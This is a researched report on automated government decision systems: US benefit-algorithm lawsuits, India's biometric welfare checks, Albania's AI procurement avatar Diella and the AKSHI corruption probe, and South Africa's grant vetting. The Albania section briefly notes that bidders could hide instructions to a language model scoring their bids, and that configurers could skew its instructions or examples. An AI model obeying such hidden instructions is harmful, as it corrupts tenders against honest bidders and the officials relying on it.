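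| Bauserman, Michigan | Damages for a due process violation | The right to seek money from the state | The design of future systems |
| Cahoo, Michigan | Damages under federal civil rights law | A chance to pursue the vendors, but not the two supervisors | The design of future systems |

The Idaho ruling changed the rule itself the most, because the judge examined how the department had built the formula. The Arkansas ruling stopped the algorithm sooner but gave the state no reason to correct its errors. Damages may make the next agency more careful, though taxpayers pay them and the people who wrote the rules may have left by then.

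### Contracts, copyright and responsibility

In Michigan, FAST Enterprises configured and coded MiDAS under a contract with the state. An agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled the decision rules. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, managed the project and gave advice, but it had no power to set policy either. On paper, then, the companies only carried out the agency's policy.

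CSG's advice had still been influential. It recommended spreading a claimant's earnings over time when the employer had not replied and the claimant had no credible figures, a limited version of the averaging in Robodebt. It also wanted the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to accuse people of fraud, and to reduce the number of questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. But CSG also recommended telling people clearly what the agency suspected and having an examiner review the software's proposed decisions. The agency automated the findings without adopting these safeguards.

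Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped to write the forms. Both companies argued that claimants could not sue private contractors like them for violating constitutional rights, which generally bind only the government. The judge in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2022) rejected this argument because the companies had worked so closely with the state. Their employees worked alongside the agency's, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. The judge allowed the claims to continue but did not find the companies liable.

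This result is sensible because a claimant might have nobody to sue if the vendor could blame the agency's rules and the agency could blame the vendor's code. In Arkansas, the vendor made the coding error, but claimants sued the department, which had decided to rely on the vendor's software.

In Idaho the department itself, not a vendor, called its formula a trade secret. But the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt owned the copyright to one part of the assessment, a test booklet. A few points on this test could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Claimants could look at the questions but not copy them, and the department refused to allow the booklet at hearings. The publisher feared lost sales and said that people might prepare their answers in advance. Winmill thought a court could address these concerns by restricting who saw the pages, and ordered the department to let claimants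 use the relevant parts in their appeals.

The National Health Law Program, an advocacy organisation, points out that claimants can struggle to understand a complex system even when they have the information, so disclosure alone may not be enough. By 2016 the Idaho claimants' lawyers had worked on the case for four years, and the court ordered the state to pay them $400,234 in interim fees. Someone who had lost a few thousand dollars of care could hardly have paid for that work herself.

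### Eligibility checks and the dispute in Nebraska

American agencies are about to make many more decisions of this kind. A federal budget law of July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, told states to check by January 2027 that many adults on Medicaid work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. States are supposed to use data they already have where possible, but people whose hours don't appear there have to prove them. Someone who misses a letter could therefore lose her health insurance, much as a missed letter led to a fraud finding in Michigan. The same law makes states with high error rates in food aid pay part of the benefits. That gives them a reason to look for overpayments, as the Dutch tax authority had, although underpayments also count as errors.

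Home care formulas are also still causing disputes. Nebraska uses an assessment called interRAI to allocate resources to disabled people who get care at home or in the community. The AI Incident Database's *InterRAI* lists the organisation behind it, also called interRAI, as a developer of the Arkansas algorithm. Nebraska's tool does not necessarily have the same coding errors, but *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match* (Reyes, 2026) reports a similar complaint from families there, that the results do not match their relatives' lives.

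In August 2026 the state hired the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal to review the assessment (Dunker, 2026, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*). Advocates asked Governor Jim Pillen to pause the funding cuts until the review was over (Gonzalez, 2026, *Advocates of Nebraska's 'most vulnerable' call on Pillen to pause funding cuts*). At the end of the month the state announced that it would invite proposals from vendors. *Nebraska DHHS announces a Request for Proposals* (Adams, 2026) links this decision to the concerns about interRAI. A new vendor might supply a better tool, but the state would still have to decide how much care to provide for each level of need.

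By October, the Disability Alliance of Nebraska wanted Pillen to replace two top health officials (Reyes, 2026, *Nebraska disability advocates call for major change to DHHS over assessment frustrations*). That month, a father and disability advocate sued the health department over delays in releasing public records (Stanton, 2026, *Nebraska Disability Advocate Sues DHHS Over Public Records Delays*).

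## Biometric welfare payments in India

Indian state governments introduced fingerprint checks for welfare payments mainly because local officials and shopkeepers were keeping wages and food meant for the poor. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested two of these reforms in large randomised trials, in Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand. Theft fell in both states. No group of recipients appeared to lose out in Andhra Pradesh, but in Jharkhand 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point.

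### How officials took workers' wages

India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme promises every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. In Andhra Pradesh, an official called a field assistant recorded who had worked, and the state sent the wages to the workers' post office accounts. Many workers, especially those who could not read, gave the field assistant their passbooks. He withdrew their wages and handed out the cash in the village.

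This let the field assistant steal in two ways. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) gives the example of a worker who has earned 100 rupees. The field assistant reports that the worker is owed 150 but pays him 90, keeping 50 rupees of the government's money and 10 of the worker's. The worker may notice the missing 10, but he has no way of knowing about the 50. Some field assistants also claimed wages for people who did not exist, or for real people they had neither employed nor paid.

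The state also paid small pensions to poor people who were old, widowed or disabled. A village officer handed these out in cash every month in return for a signature or thumbprint on paper. Less of this money went missing, probably because each pensioner was owed a fixed monthly amount and knew what it was.

### The smartcard trial in Andhra Pradesh

The state took recipients' fingerprints and gave them a card with a chip. To collect her wages, a worker put the card into a device and scanned whichever of her ten fingers it selected at random. The device compared the scan with the record on the card. If they matched, a payment agent gave her the cash and the device printed a receipt. Banks now managed the payments through new agents, women who lived in the villages and, under the state's rules, could not be related to village officials. The field assistant still recorded the work, but he could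 no longer collect a cardholder's pay without her fingerprint.

The trial covered 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. A lottery assigned 112 subdistricts to get the system first and 45 to get it more than two years later. In 2012 the researchers surveyed about 8,100 households and compared their answers with the government's payment records.

| Outcome | Without the reform | Effect of the reform |
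|---|---|---|
| Time spent collecting a wage payment | 112 minutes | 22 minutes less |
| Wait between work and payment | 34 days | 5.8 to 10 days less |
| Household's weekly earnings from the scheme | 146 rupees | 35 rupees more |
| Share of wage spending that went missing | 30.7 per cent | 12.7 points less |
| Share of pension spending that went missing | About 6 per cent | 2.8 points less |
| Households that got work during the study period | 42 per cent | 7.1 points more |

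Government spending did not change, so the extra money workers received must have come from what officials had been taking. The share of wage money that went missing fell by 12.7 points, or about 41 per cent. This estimate is imprecise because households had 1.9 job cards on average, and the researchers had to correct for this when estimating how much official spending belonged to each household. The finding that workers received more while the government spent the same is more certain because it does not depend on that correction.

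Most of the improvement came from people who had been workers only on paper. Without the reform, 26 per cent of the job cards with official payments belonged to real households that reported receiving nothing. The reform cut this by about 8 percentage points. Field assistants apparently could not make up the loss by inventing more work elsewhere, because the scheme's budget was capped. They seem to have given these people real jobs instead, which would explain why more households found work.

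The new payment agents probably made payments faster, while the fingerprint checks probably reduced the amount of money that went missing. In villages that had switched to the new system, people without cards got their wages as quickly as cardholders, but the amount going missing fell only for cardholders. This comparison was not randomised, and people who enrolled may have differed from those who did not. If this explanation is right, a government that only wants to pay people on time does not need to take their fingerprints.

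After two years, only about half of the payments went to people with cards. Everyone else could still collect cash from the agent, who checked their papers and recorded the payment by hand. This left a way to steal, and the reform did not measurably reduce the number of non-existent households on the lists. The researchers at first considered the manual payments a loophole, but later suspected they were an important reason the reform had not shut out legitimate recipients.

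In a survey, at least 90 per cent of people who had used or enrolled for a smartcard preferred the new system. The state nevertheless almost scrapped it in 2013, because local officials, whose illicit income was falling, mostly told political leaders bad stories about it. The survey helped to save it. The reform cost about $4 million for the wage scheme in the study districts and reduced theft by an estimated $38.5 million a year. Andhra Pradesh had a reputation for good administration and put a lot of senior officials' time into the project, so other states could not count on the same result.

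### Food rations in Jharkhand

India also distributes grain to poor households through local ration shops. The grain is now free, but households paid a heavily subsidised price at the time of the Jharkhand trial. The government sends each shop's dealer enough grain for the households on his list. He can steal by recording grain as collected by people who never came, or by giving customers less than they are owed and selling the rest at the market price.

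In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied a reform of this system in Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states. The reform had two phases, which they describe in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India. In the first, the state put electronic machines in ration shops. Households had to link their ration cards to Aadhaar, the national identity number tied to people's fingerprints and iris scans, and a member had to scan a finger to buy grain. The researchers randomised the order in which areas with about 15 million beneficiaries in total started using the machines.

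This phase did not reduce theft or government spending. It slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting rations, and households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number received about 10 per cent less. Spending could hardly have fallen, because the state kept sending dealers the full amount of grain whatever their machines recorded. Fingerprint checks show who came to the shop but not how much food she took home, so they do not stop dealers from giving customers less than they are owed. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, activists and researchers had pointed out that dealers mostly stole this way.

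In the second phase, the state began to compare the grain it had delivered with the sales recorded on the machines, and cut later deliveries by the amount each dealer should still have had in stock. Suppose a dealer receives 1,000 kilograms for 40 households and his machine records sales of 800. The state assumes he has 200 left and sends 800 the next month. If he has already sold the 200 on the black market, he has only 800 kilograms for households that are owed 1,000. He can give each of them 20 kilograms instead of 25, or turn eight of them away. An honest dealer could face the same shortage if he had given grain to people whose fingerprints did not scan and the machine had not recorded it.

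Once reconciliation started, government spending on grain fell and dealers stole less. But between about a fifth and a third of the reduction in spending came from legitimate recipients getting less grain.

In a rejoinder also titled *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors objected that summaries of the study gave the impression that an experiment had shown fingerprint checks reduced theft. They are right about the first phase, which was randomised and found no such reduction. The evidence for the second phase comes from what changed when reconciliation began. That is weaker than evidence from random assignment, but cutting deliveries reduces spending, so the main uncertainty is how the loss was divided between dealers and recipients.

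### Why Jharkhand's recipients fared worse

Fingerprint checks suited the kind of theft common in Andhra Pradesh. Field assistants there stole mostly by claiming wages in other people's names, and only about 2 per cent of workers reported paying a bribe to collect their money. Requiring the worker's own fingerprint blocks these false claims directly. In Jharkhand, however, the dealer operated the machine himself and could still hand over too little grain after a successful scan.

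The two states also used the savings differently. Andhra Pradesh kept its spending the same, so money that officials could no longer take went to workers. Jharkhand sent dealers less grain, so the government kept the savings. When the state wrongly assumed that a dealer still had grain, people's rations fell short by that amount.

The fallback mattered most for people the system failed to recognise. In Andhra Pradesh, a worker without a card could still collect her wages, and the government bore the risk that she was an impostor. In Jharkhand, a family that could not link its number or scan a finger might go without food. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar later reviewed both trials and listed building in safeguards first among their five suggestions for governments that use biometrics.

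### How Telangana removed people from its ration lists

Telangana, which split from Andhra Pradesh in 2014, uses a system called Samagra Vedika to judge whether people are poor enough for welfare. It combines records about each person from several databases. According to an investigation on the website of the Pulitzer Center, a journalism foundation, the state's police first used the system to identify criminals. The system has to decide when two records describe the same person, and a wrong match can make a poor household appear to own a car.

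The software mistook Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller and the late husband of a widow named Bee, for Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Officials had to give reasons and evidence to depart from the software's finding but not to accept it, and in this case they accepted it. Amnesty International (2024) raised concerns about the effect of such errors on people's rights to social security and privacy. Bee would have passed a fingerprint check, since nobody doubted who she was.

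Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The state initially claimed that all of them were fraudulent. The software may not account for all the cancellations, because South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) dates its use from 2016. Some of the cards probably were duplicates or belonged to people who no longer qualified. But because the state gave no notice, families that still qualified could not object until they had lost their rations.

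SQ Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, took the state to court. In The Siasat Daily's *Hyderabad cancelled ration cards from 2016 to be reverified*, he said the software would merge two people who had the same name and lived in the same area. The High Court dismissed the case because the pandemic lockdown had ended. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered Telangana to check all the cancelled cards in the field. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reports that the court also told officials to deal quickly with cardholders' complaints. (A lakh is 100,000.) The order was valuable because it covered people who had never complained, but the state had to do the fieldwork years after it had stopped the food.

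Bee and at least four other women also went to the High Court. In November 2023 the court found two of the petitioners eligible, but they had to wait for the state to issue new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. Posidex, the company that runs Samagra Vedika for the state, did not answer the journalists' questions. In January 2024 Telangana was using the same system to screen new applications.

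### Face scans and new fallback rules in 2026

Biometric checks are now close to universal in India's ration shops. The central government says that 99.7 per cent of ration cards are linked to Aadhaar and 99.8 per cent of shops have electronic machines (Kashmir Life, *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*). These figures do not cover how often a scan fails or what happens to the customer when it does.

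The checks are also spreading to other benefits and starting to use face recognition. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) reports that people need a biometric check to get subsidised cooking gas from 1 October. The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) reported that the Aadhaar authority had introduced face recognition for rations. Samachar Jagat's *Ration Card Rule* (2026) reports that Delhi plans to require a face scan and a QR code before shops hand over food.

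Iris scans can help people whose fingerprints have worn away. The newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) describes a district that put iris scanners in all 471 of its ration shops, mainly for old people and labourers. But anyone who has had a lens put in their eye since joining Aadhaar must update their record before they can get food this way. Old people are the most likely to have had cataract surgery, so iris scans may fail some of the people who need them most. Scanners and apps also need staff who can make them work. Della Lena and Crispino interviewed seven workers at village childcare centres for *In Andhra’s tribal Anganwadis, digital apps are adding to workers’ burdens*, and the workers complained of poor or absent connections and faults in the apps.

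In September the central government said it would disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October. Households have three months to reactivate them by verifying their eligibility electronically, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). The government disables the cards first and leaves households to prove that they still qualify, which may be hard for families who have moved away for work. In a parliamentary question published as *Cancellation of Ration Cards Due to e-KYC* (2024), the MP Sasikanth Senthil had already asked whether mandatory electronic verification was excluding genuine cardholders, particularly migrants.

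Another part of the government, the social justice ministry, has moved towards the Andhra Pradesh approach. On 14 October 2026 it issued rules that let people get benefits without Aadhaar, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) (see also Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ*, 2026). But a different ministry runs the ration system, so the new rules may not help a family whose scan fails at a ration shop. Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) reports that in November a central government minister suggested using biometrics and voter identity numbers for welfare payments instead of the Aadhaar card, because the card was too easy to obtain.

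### From the middleman to the database

The Andhra Pradesh trial shows that software can take power from people who abuse it. The field assistant had controlled workers' pay because he held their passbooks and they could not see what he claimed in their names. Once payment required the workers' fingerprints, he lost much of that control and they received more money. Albania's government hopes for a similar result from using AI in public contracting, though awarding a contract requires judgements that checking a fingerprint does not.

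The reforms also gave power to whoever runs the database and decides what happens when it does not recognise someone. In Andhra Pradesh, senior officials used this power to keep paying people by hand. In Jharkhand they used it to cut deliveries, and in Telangana to cancel cards without notice. A corrupt field assistant could cheat the workers in his village, but an official who changes a matching rule or a definition of "inactive" can cut off food to families across a state. Those families may find him harder to reach than the field assistant, whom they knew by name.

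## Albania's AI minister for public tenders

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included a piece of software he called Diella. He said it would oversee public procurement, through which the government pays companies for things such as roads and hospital equipment. More than a year later, the government is only starting to build the system in which Diella will help judge tenders. Prosecutors suspect that leaders of the agency that made Diella rigged tenders.

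### The promise of an incorruptible minister

Rama promised that Diella would help make Albania's tenders "100% free of corruption", according to the law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Diella was meant to assess every bid independently. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Rama described Diella as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

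The best argument for giving tenders to software is that it lacks the personal ties and fears that can corrupt an official. The person who scores the bids may have a cousin at one company, owe his job to a politician who favours another, and fear what the owner of a third might do to him. Software could apply the same criteria to a stranger's bid as to one from the minister's friend, and record every score. Rama has called Albania "a country of cousins", where total fairness is difficult. He had reason to try something drastic, since a former president and the mayor of Tirana were already in jail on charges of corruption and money laundering. Software has also reduced theft in India, through biometric wage payments.

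### What Diella has done so far

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it answered questions and guided people through applications. The National Agency for the Information Society, known as AKSHI, developed it with Microsoft and reports directly to Rama, according to Anliker, a journalist at the Swiss newspaper NZZ. Diella also used technology from OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Diella had helped users with about a million enquiries and documents by the time Rama promoted it.

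This work may already reduce petty bribery, because someone who can order a certificate online doesn't have to pay a clerk to hurry it along. But issuing a certificate is much simpler than deciding which of five companies should build a hospital, and there is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. In October 2025 the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot" in DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). According to Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026), it was still a chatbot in February 2026.

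The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave autumn 2027 as the target for bringing AI into procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's government press release *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. On 17 November 2026, in a speech published in the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. He said Diella was being prepared to help with every stage, including technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. It would also assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so businesses would no longer have to collect documents before bidding.

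The same day, Rama announced a second avatar, Gjoni, which will work on procurement alongside Diella, and said that decision-making "will again be human", according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*. This plan is more cautious than the one he announced in 2025, and probably better. But it weakens the original promise, because a bidder can still bribe or threaten the official who has the final say.

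Some descriptions of Diella's success are hard to reconcile with this timetable. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarises a New York Times article, cites experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who wrote in December 2025 that the AI ministry had made decisions on public tenders more efficient and impartial. Tenders may have improved for other reasons, but Diella can hardly have made decisions fairer before the government had built the system it was meant to work in.

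### Who is legally responsible

Diella is not legally a minister. According to DW, the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, and Akin notes that ministers must be adult citizens of sound mind. President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing 16 ministers left Diella out. According to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, Begaj's earlier decree appointing Rama as prime minister made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence called Diella. The Albanian Government's cabinet list uses almost the same words.

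When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he avoided calling Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported. Gazmend Bardhi of the opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional and said that the prime minister's "buffoonery" could not become law, according to India TV. On 18 September the government played parliament a video speech by the avatar that described Diella as constitutional. Opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. The cabinet's programme still passed, with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

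On paper, then, it is clearer who is responsible in Albania than in most of the earlier cases. Rama accepted responsibility for both creating and operating the system, so he cannot easily blame a vendor or a junior official if it goes wrong. But he presented the software to the public as a colleague with its own job. Tirana Times quotes an Albanian who predicted on Facebook that the stealing would continue "but now the blame will go to Diella".

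The first person to take the matter to court had to sue the people and institutions behind the avatar. Anila Bisha, an actor, says she agreed in December 2024 to lend her face and voice to the e-Albania chatbot for a year, and that nobody told her it would become a minister. She is suing Rama, the cabinet, AKSHI and the company that helped produce the avatar for €1 million in damages. The government says her claim has no basis.

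DW reported that the government had not disclosed what data Diella used, how its code worked or who supervised it. The role of outsiders is also unclear. According to Tirana Times, the Tony Blair Institute, a consultancy and think tank founded by the former British prime minister, has publicly presented a "Diella 2.0" as part of its work on digital government. The decree makes Rama responsible, but a bidder can't tell from that who writes the software's instructions.

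### How a person could steer an automated tender

Suppose a hospital wants a new patient records system. Company A offers one for €1 million, and Company B offers a better one for €1.25 million. Software scores the quality of each bid from 0 to 100 and gives A 70 and B 90. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price, and a more expensive one gets proportionally fewer, so B gets 100 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 80. Each bid's total score depends on how much weight the hospital gives to price.

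| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €1,000,000 | €1,250,000 |
| Price score | 100 | 80 |
| Quality score | 70 | 90 |
| Total if price counts for 60% | 60 + 28 = **88** | 48 + 36 = 84 |
| Total if price counts for 40% | 40 + 42 = 82 | 32 + 54 = **86** |

Bidder A wins if price counts for 60 per cent of the score, bidder B wins if it counts for 40, and they tie at 50. The software calculates correctly in every case, so changing the weight given to price can change the winner without any bribery.

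Either weight is acceptable. A hospital that would suffer badly from a poor records system may be right to pay more for a good one. AFoCO's *Comprehensive Procurement Policy* (2026), the rulebook of an Asian forestry organisation, allows evaluations in which price counts for only 10 to 20 per cent. But officials who have dealt with the same suppliers for years often know roughly what each will offer, and can then favour B by choosing the weights, even if they publish them before any bids arrive. More crudely, they can specify a feature that only B sells, in which case the software never scores A.

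Whoever decides which bidders to admit can also change the result, even without excluding A. With the 60 per cent weight on price, A beats B. Suppose a third company then offers a nearly useless system for €625,000. It gets 10 points for quality and, as the cheapest bidder, 100 for price, while A's price score falls to 62.5 and B's to 50. The totals are now 65.5 for A, 66 for B and 64 for the third company, so B wins although neither A nor B has changed its bid. A minimum quality score would have kept the third company out, but somebody has to set that minimum.

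Errors in the data could also affect who wins a tender. If Diella fills in each company's file from public registers, a false tax debt or a missing licence in one of them could disqualify an honest bidder. Such errors can happen without anyone intending them. In Telangana, a wrong match between records made a rickshaw puller look like a car owner.

The quality scores may be the easiest part to manipulate unnoticed. If a language model reads the bids, the people who configure it choose its instructions and the past bids that serve as examples of good work. With price at 40 per cent, A would need only seven more points for quality to overtake B. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, warns that a government could tamper with the code or the training data to help its favourites "without leaving a trace". Bidders might also try to influence the scores by hiding instructions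 to the model in their documents. By contrast, a losing company can at least see a weight printed in the tender documents and object to it.

The last stage, objecting, also depends on people. Company A can complain that the specification was written around company B's product, but if someone frightens A into withdrawing the complaint, B keeps the contract even if the software scored the bids fairly. Albanian prosecutors say this happened at AKSHI.

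### The AKSHI investigation

In December 2025 a special court placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Prosecutors from SPAK, Albania's special office against corruption and organised crime, suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that the court imposed restrictions on eight people, including three businessmen whom prosecutors accused of helping the scheme with false invoices and sham participation in tenders.

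SPAK alleges that two other businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, led the group. The accusations against them include using violence against competitors, unlawfully depriving someone of liberty, violating equality in tenders and money laundering. French authorities arrested Beqiraj on 24 July 2026 after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant, and Albanian police arrested Agasi on 26 August.

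Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) gives the fullest account of the allegations. SPAK has investigated 19 AKSHI tenders worth up to about €59 million in total. Prosecutors say the group chose the winners in advance, inflated the prices and forced rivals to drop their complaints. They suspect someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen tenders. AKSHI awarded some of the contracts under procedures classified as state secrets, which made it harder for outsiders to notice anything wrong.

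No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in mid-August that prosecutors had charged Karçanaj and Delibashi with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but had not indicted any of the accused. A court had approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeal court later overturned part of the seizure. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that on 12 October Karçanaj, by then the agency's former director, was still under investigation and had to report regularly to prosecutors. It adds that SPAK suspects someone wrote the criteria of some tenders to favour particular companies.

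According to bne IntelliNews, the suspect tenders did not include the contracts for developing Diella, and there is no evidence that Diella helped to award any of them. The case therefore can't show whether the software would evaluate bids fairly, but it does illustrate how little fair evaluation might have helped. If the allegations are true, the group fixed the result through the criteria, sham bidders and threats to anyone who complained, so a program that evaluated the bids fairly would still have given the contract to the company the group had already picked.

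### The government's defence and the critics' reply

Rama's government argues that Diella will reduce contact between officials and businesses, and that people will be able to audit its work. In November 2026, Rama responded to the fear of a black box by saying that losing bidders would be able to go through the records one by one and check them by hand, because the process would not be "closed" inside Diella's screen. If he keeps this promise, it will answer much of Kayser-Bril's objection, which assumes that nobody can inspect the system.

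He also presents Diella as the next step in reforms that Albania needs to join the European Union, which it hopes to do by 2030. He said that 31 per cent of procurement procedures in 2012 were direct negotiations without a competition, compared with 2.4 per cent last year. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts had only one bidder, against 32.3 per cent in the EU. SIGMA, a European programme that assesses public administration, gave Albania's procurement 81 points out of 100, the highest score in the region.

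These figures deserve some weight, but they reflect Albania's progress before Diella had any role in tenders. If anything, they suggest that ordinary procurement law can achieve a lot without an AI minister. The number of bidders is also a poor test for the kind of fraud SPAK alleges, because sham bidders make a rigged tender look competitive.

The government's better defence is the investigation itself. In a New York Times article that Alfapress translated, an academic named Hoxhaj said he understood the scepticism but pointed out that the government had not interfered in the case. SPAK has also arrested a deputy prime minister and other powerful politicians. Its power to arrest the people who run the software is a more convincing safeguard than the fact that software has no relatives to favour.

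Critics reply that technology can't replace the will to fight corruption. Social Europe's *Albania’s AI Minister Cannot Fix What Citizens No Longer Trust* cites a 2024 survey in which only 11.6 per cent of Albanians said they trusted public institutions, less than half the average for the Western Balkans. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar had drawn the opposition into arguing about Diella instead of the government's legitimacy and programme. His complaint fits Diella's first year well, when it had a minister's title but no tenders to judge.

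The more practical weakness is that the records Rama described would let losing bidders check that the software had added up their points correctly, but would not necessarily explain why price counted for 40 per cent. A company that the specification had kept out of the tender would have no score to check.

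## Appeals against automated decisions

South Africa pays R370 a month, about $23, to roughly eight million adults who have almost no income. Software vets them every month, and anyone it turns down can appeal. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports a claim by Jason Brickhill, a lawyer for two groups suing the government, that people file a million appeals a month and lose 99 per cent of them. The more likely explanation for a failure rate that high is that the regulations barred people from adding evidence on appeal, although it could also mean that the software hardly ever makes mistakes.

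### How South Africa's relief grant works

The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people whom the pandemic had left without an income. Applicants must be aged 18 to 59 and have no more than R624 a month, which is below the food poverty line of R855.

*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court's judgment on the grant, describes two automated checks. One searches for the applicant in government databases, such as the tax authority's records and the lists of people who receive unemployment insurance or student aid. The other obtains from her bank the total paid into her account that month. If the total is above R624, the social security agency refuses the grant, whatever the money was for. If the two checks disagree, the result of the bank check prevails.

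Suppose a woman with no income has a mother who sews clothes for people at her church, and the customers pay R700 into the daughter's account. The software counts this as the daughter's income, so the agency refuses her. *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey respondent with a similar arrangement, and others who failed the check on their bank accounts because of a loan or a gift.

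According to the South African Government's *SASSA Plan Reduces SRD Grant Rejection Rates*, the agency turned down about 1.9 million existing recipients in the month it added the bank check. It agreed to reconsider the check, but regulations of April 2022 kept it. Those regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and required everyone to apply online. Within a month of the regulations, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million because only half as many people applied. The agency approved 69 per cent of applications both before and after. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) instead attributes the drop to the digital process. A legal settlement later raised the income limit to R624.

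### An appeal that could not consider new evidence

An applicant has 90 days to appeal on the same online platform. The case goes to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints. Under the regulations, the applicant "may not submit any evidence or information" that she did not give the agency when she applied. The application form has no place to upload such evidence, so the daughter could not submit a letter from her mother with her application or on appeal. According to Howson and colleagues, the appeal only repeated the same bank and database checks.

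The government's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, told the Supreme Court of Appeal that applicants learn why the agency refused them and can then correct their details in the relevant database, which the tribunal consults. This might help a man whom the unemployment fund still lists as a recipient, but not the daughter, because her bank's record is accurate.

In the survey, 84 per cent of respondents who had applied for the grant said they had appealed at least once, and only 5.3 per cent had ever won. These figures probably make appeals look worse than they are, because the researchers chose people who had missed the grant in at least one of three months. Their employer, the Institute for Economic Justice, is one of the groups suing the government. Still, the agency attributed 71 per cent of the refusals to another source of income, while the researchers judged from people's own accounts that only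 24 per cent had too much money to qualify. Some respondents may have hidden income, but hiding it would have to be very common to explain the gap.

The department's director of appeals, John Mokoele, has a different explanation. He credited better data checks and said that "most appellants now realise that even appealing may not yield positive results", according to The Citizen's *SRD grant Sassa turns down 10 million appeals*.

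### Why the High Court rejected the vetting

The institute and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023. By the time of the hearing, the government had conceded that the appeal was too narrow and should become a full rehearing with new evidence. Both sides also accepted that the databases were unreliable. The government argued that a wider appeal would correct any mistakes in the first decision, and that a grant on this scale needed automated checks to prevent fraud.

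In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but he ruled that these were unreasonable because they kept out people who were entitled to the grant. He called it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for updating the government's databases. He described the bank check as a "blunt instrument", a phrase from the agency's own reports. He interpreted income as regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular money that a person has a legal right to receive, so the R700 in the daughter's account is neither.

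Twala declared the bank check, the database checks, the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. He removed the word "not" from the ban, so that applicants "may" submit new evidence. But he did not accept that a better appeal would excuse a bad first decision. His reason, which is strong when the money is for food, was that people would go without it while they waited.

The judge also found that the government had kept the checks to save money. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. This gap makes the motive plausible but does not prove it. Whatever the motive, a bank check that cannot distinguish a mother's earnings from her daughter's is unreliable.

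In a second 2025 judgment under the same title, Twala allowed the government to appeal against the whole ruling. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that van Eeden warned of "administrative paralysis" if humans had to take over a system with 15 million people on it. One judge asked why staff at the agency's offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". The Treasury said the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year, but that figure depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise, not on whether applicants can add evidence.

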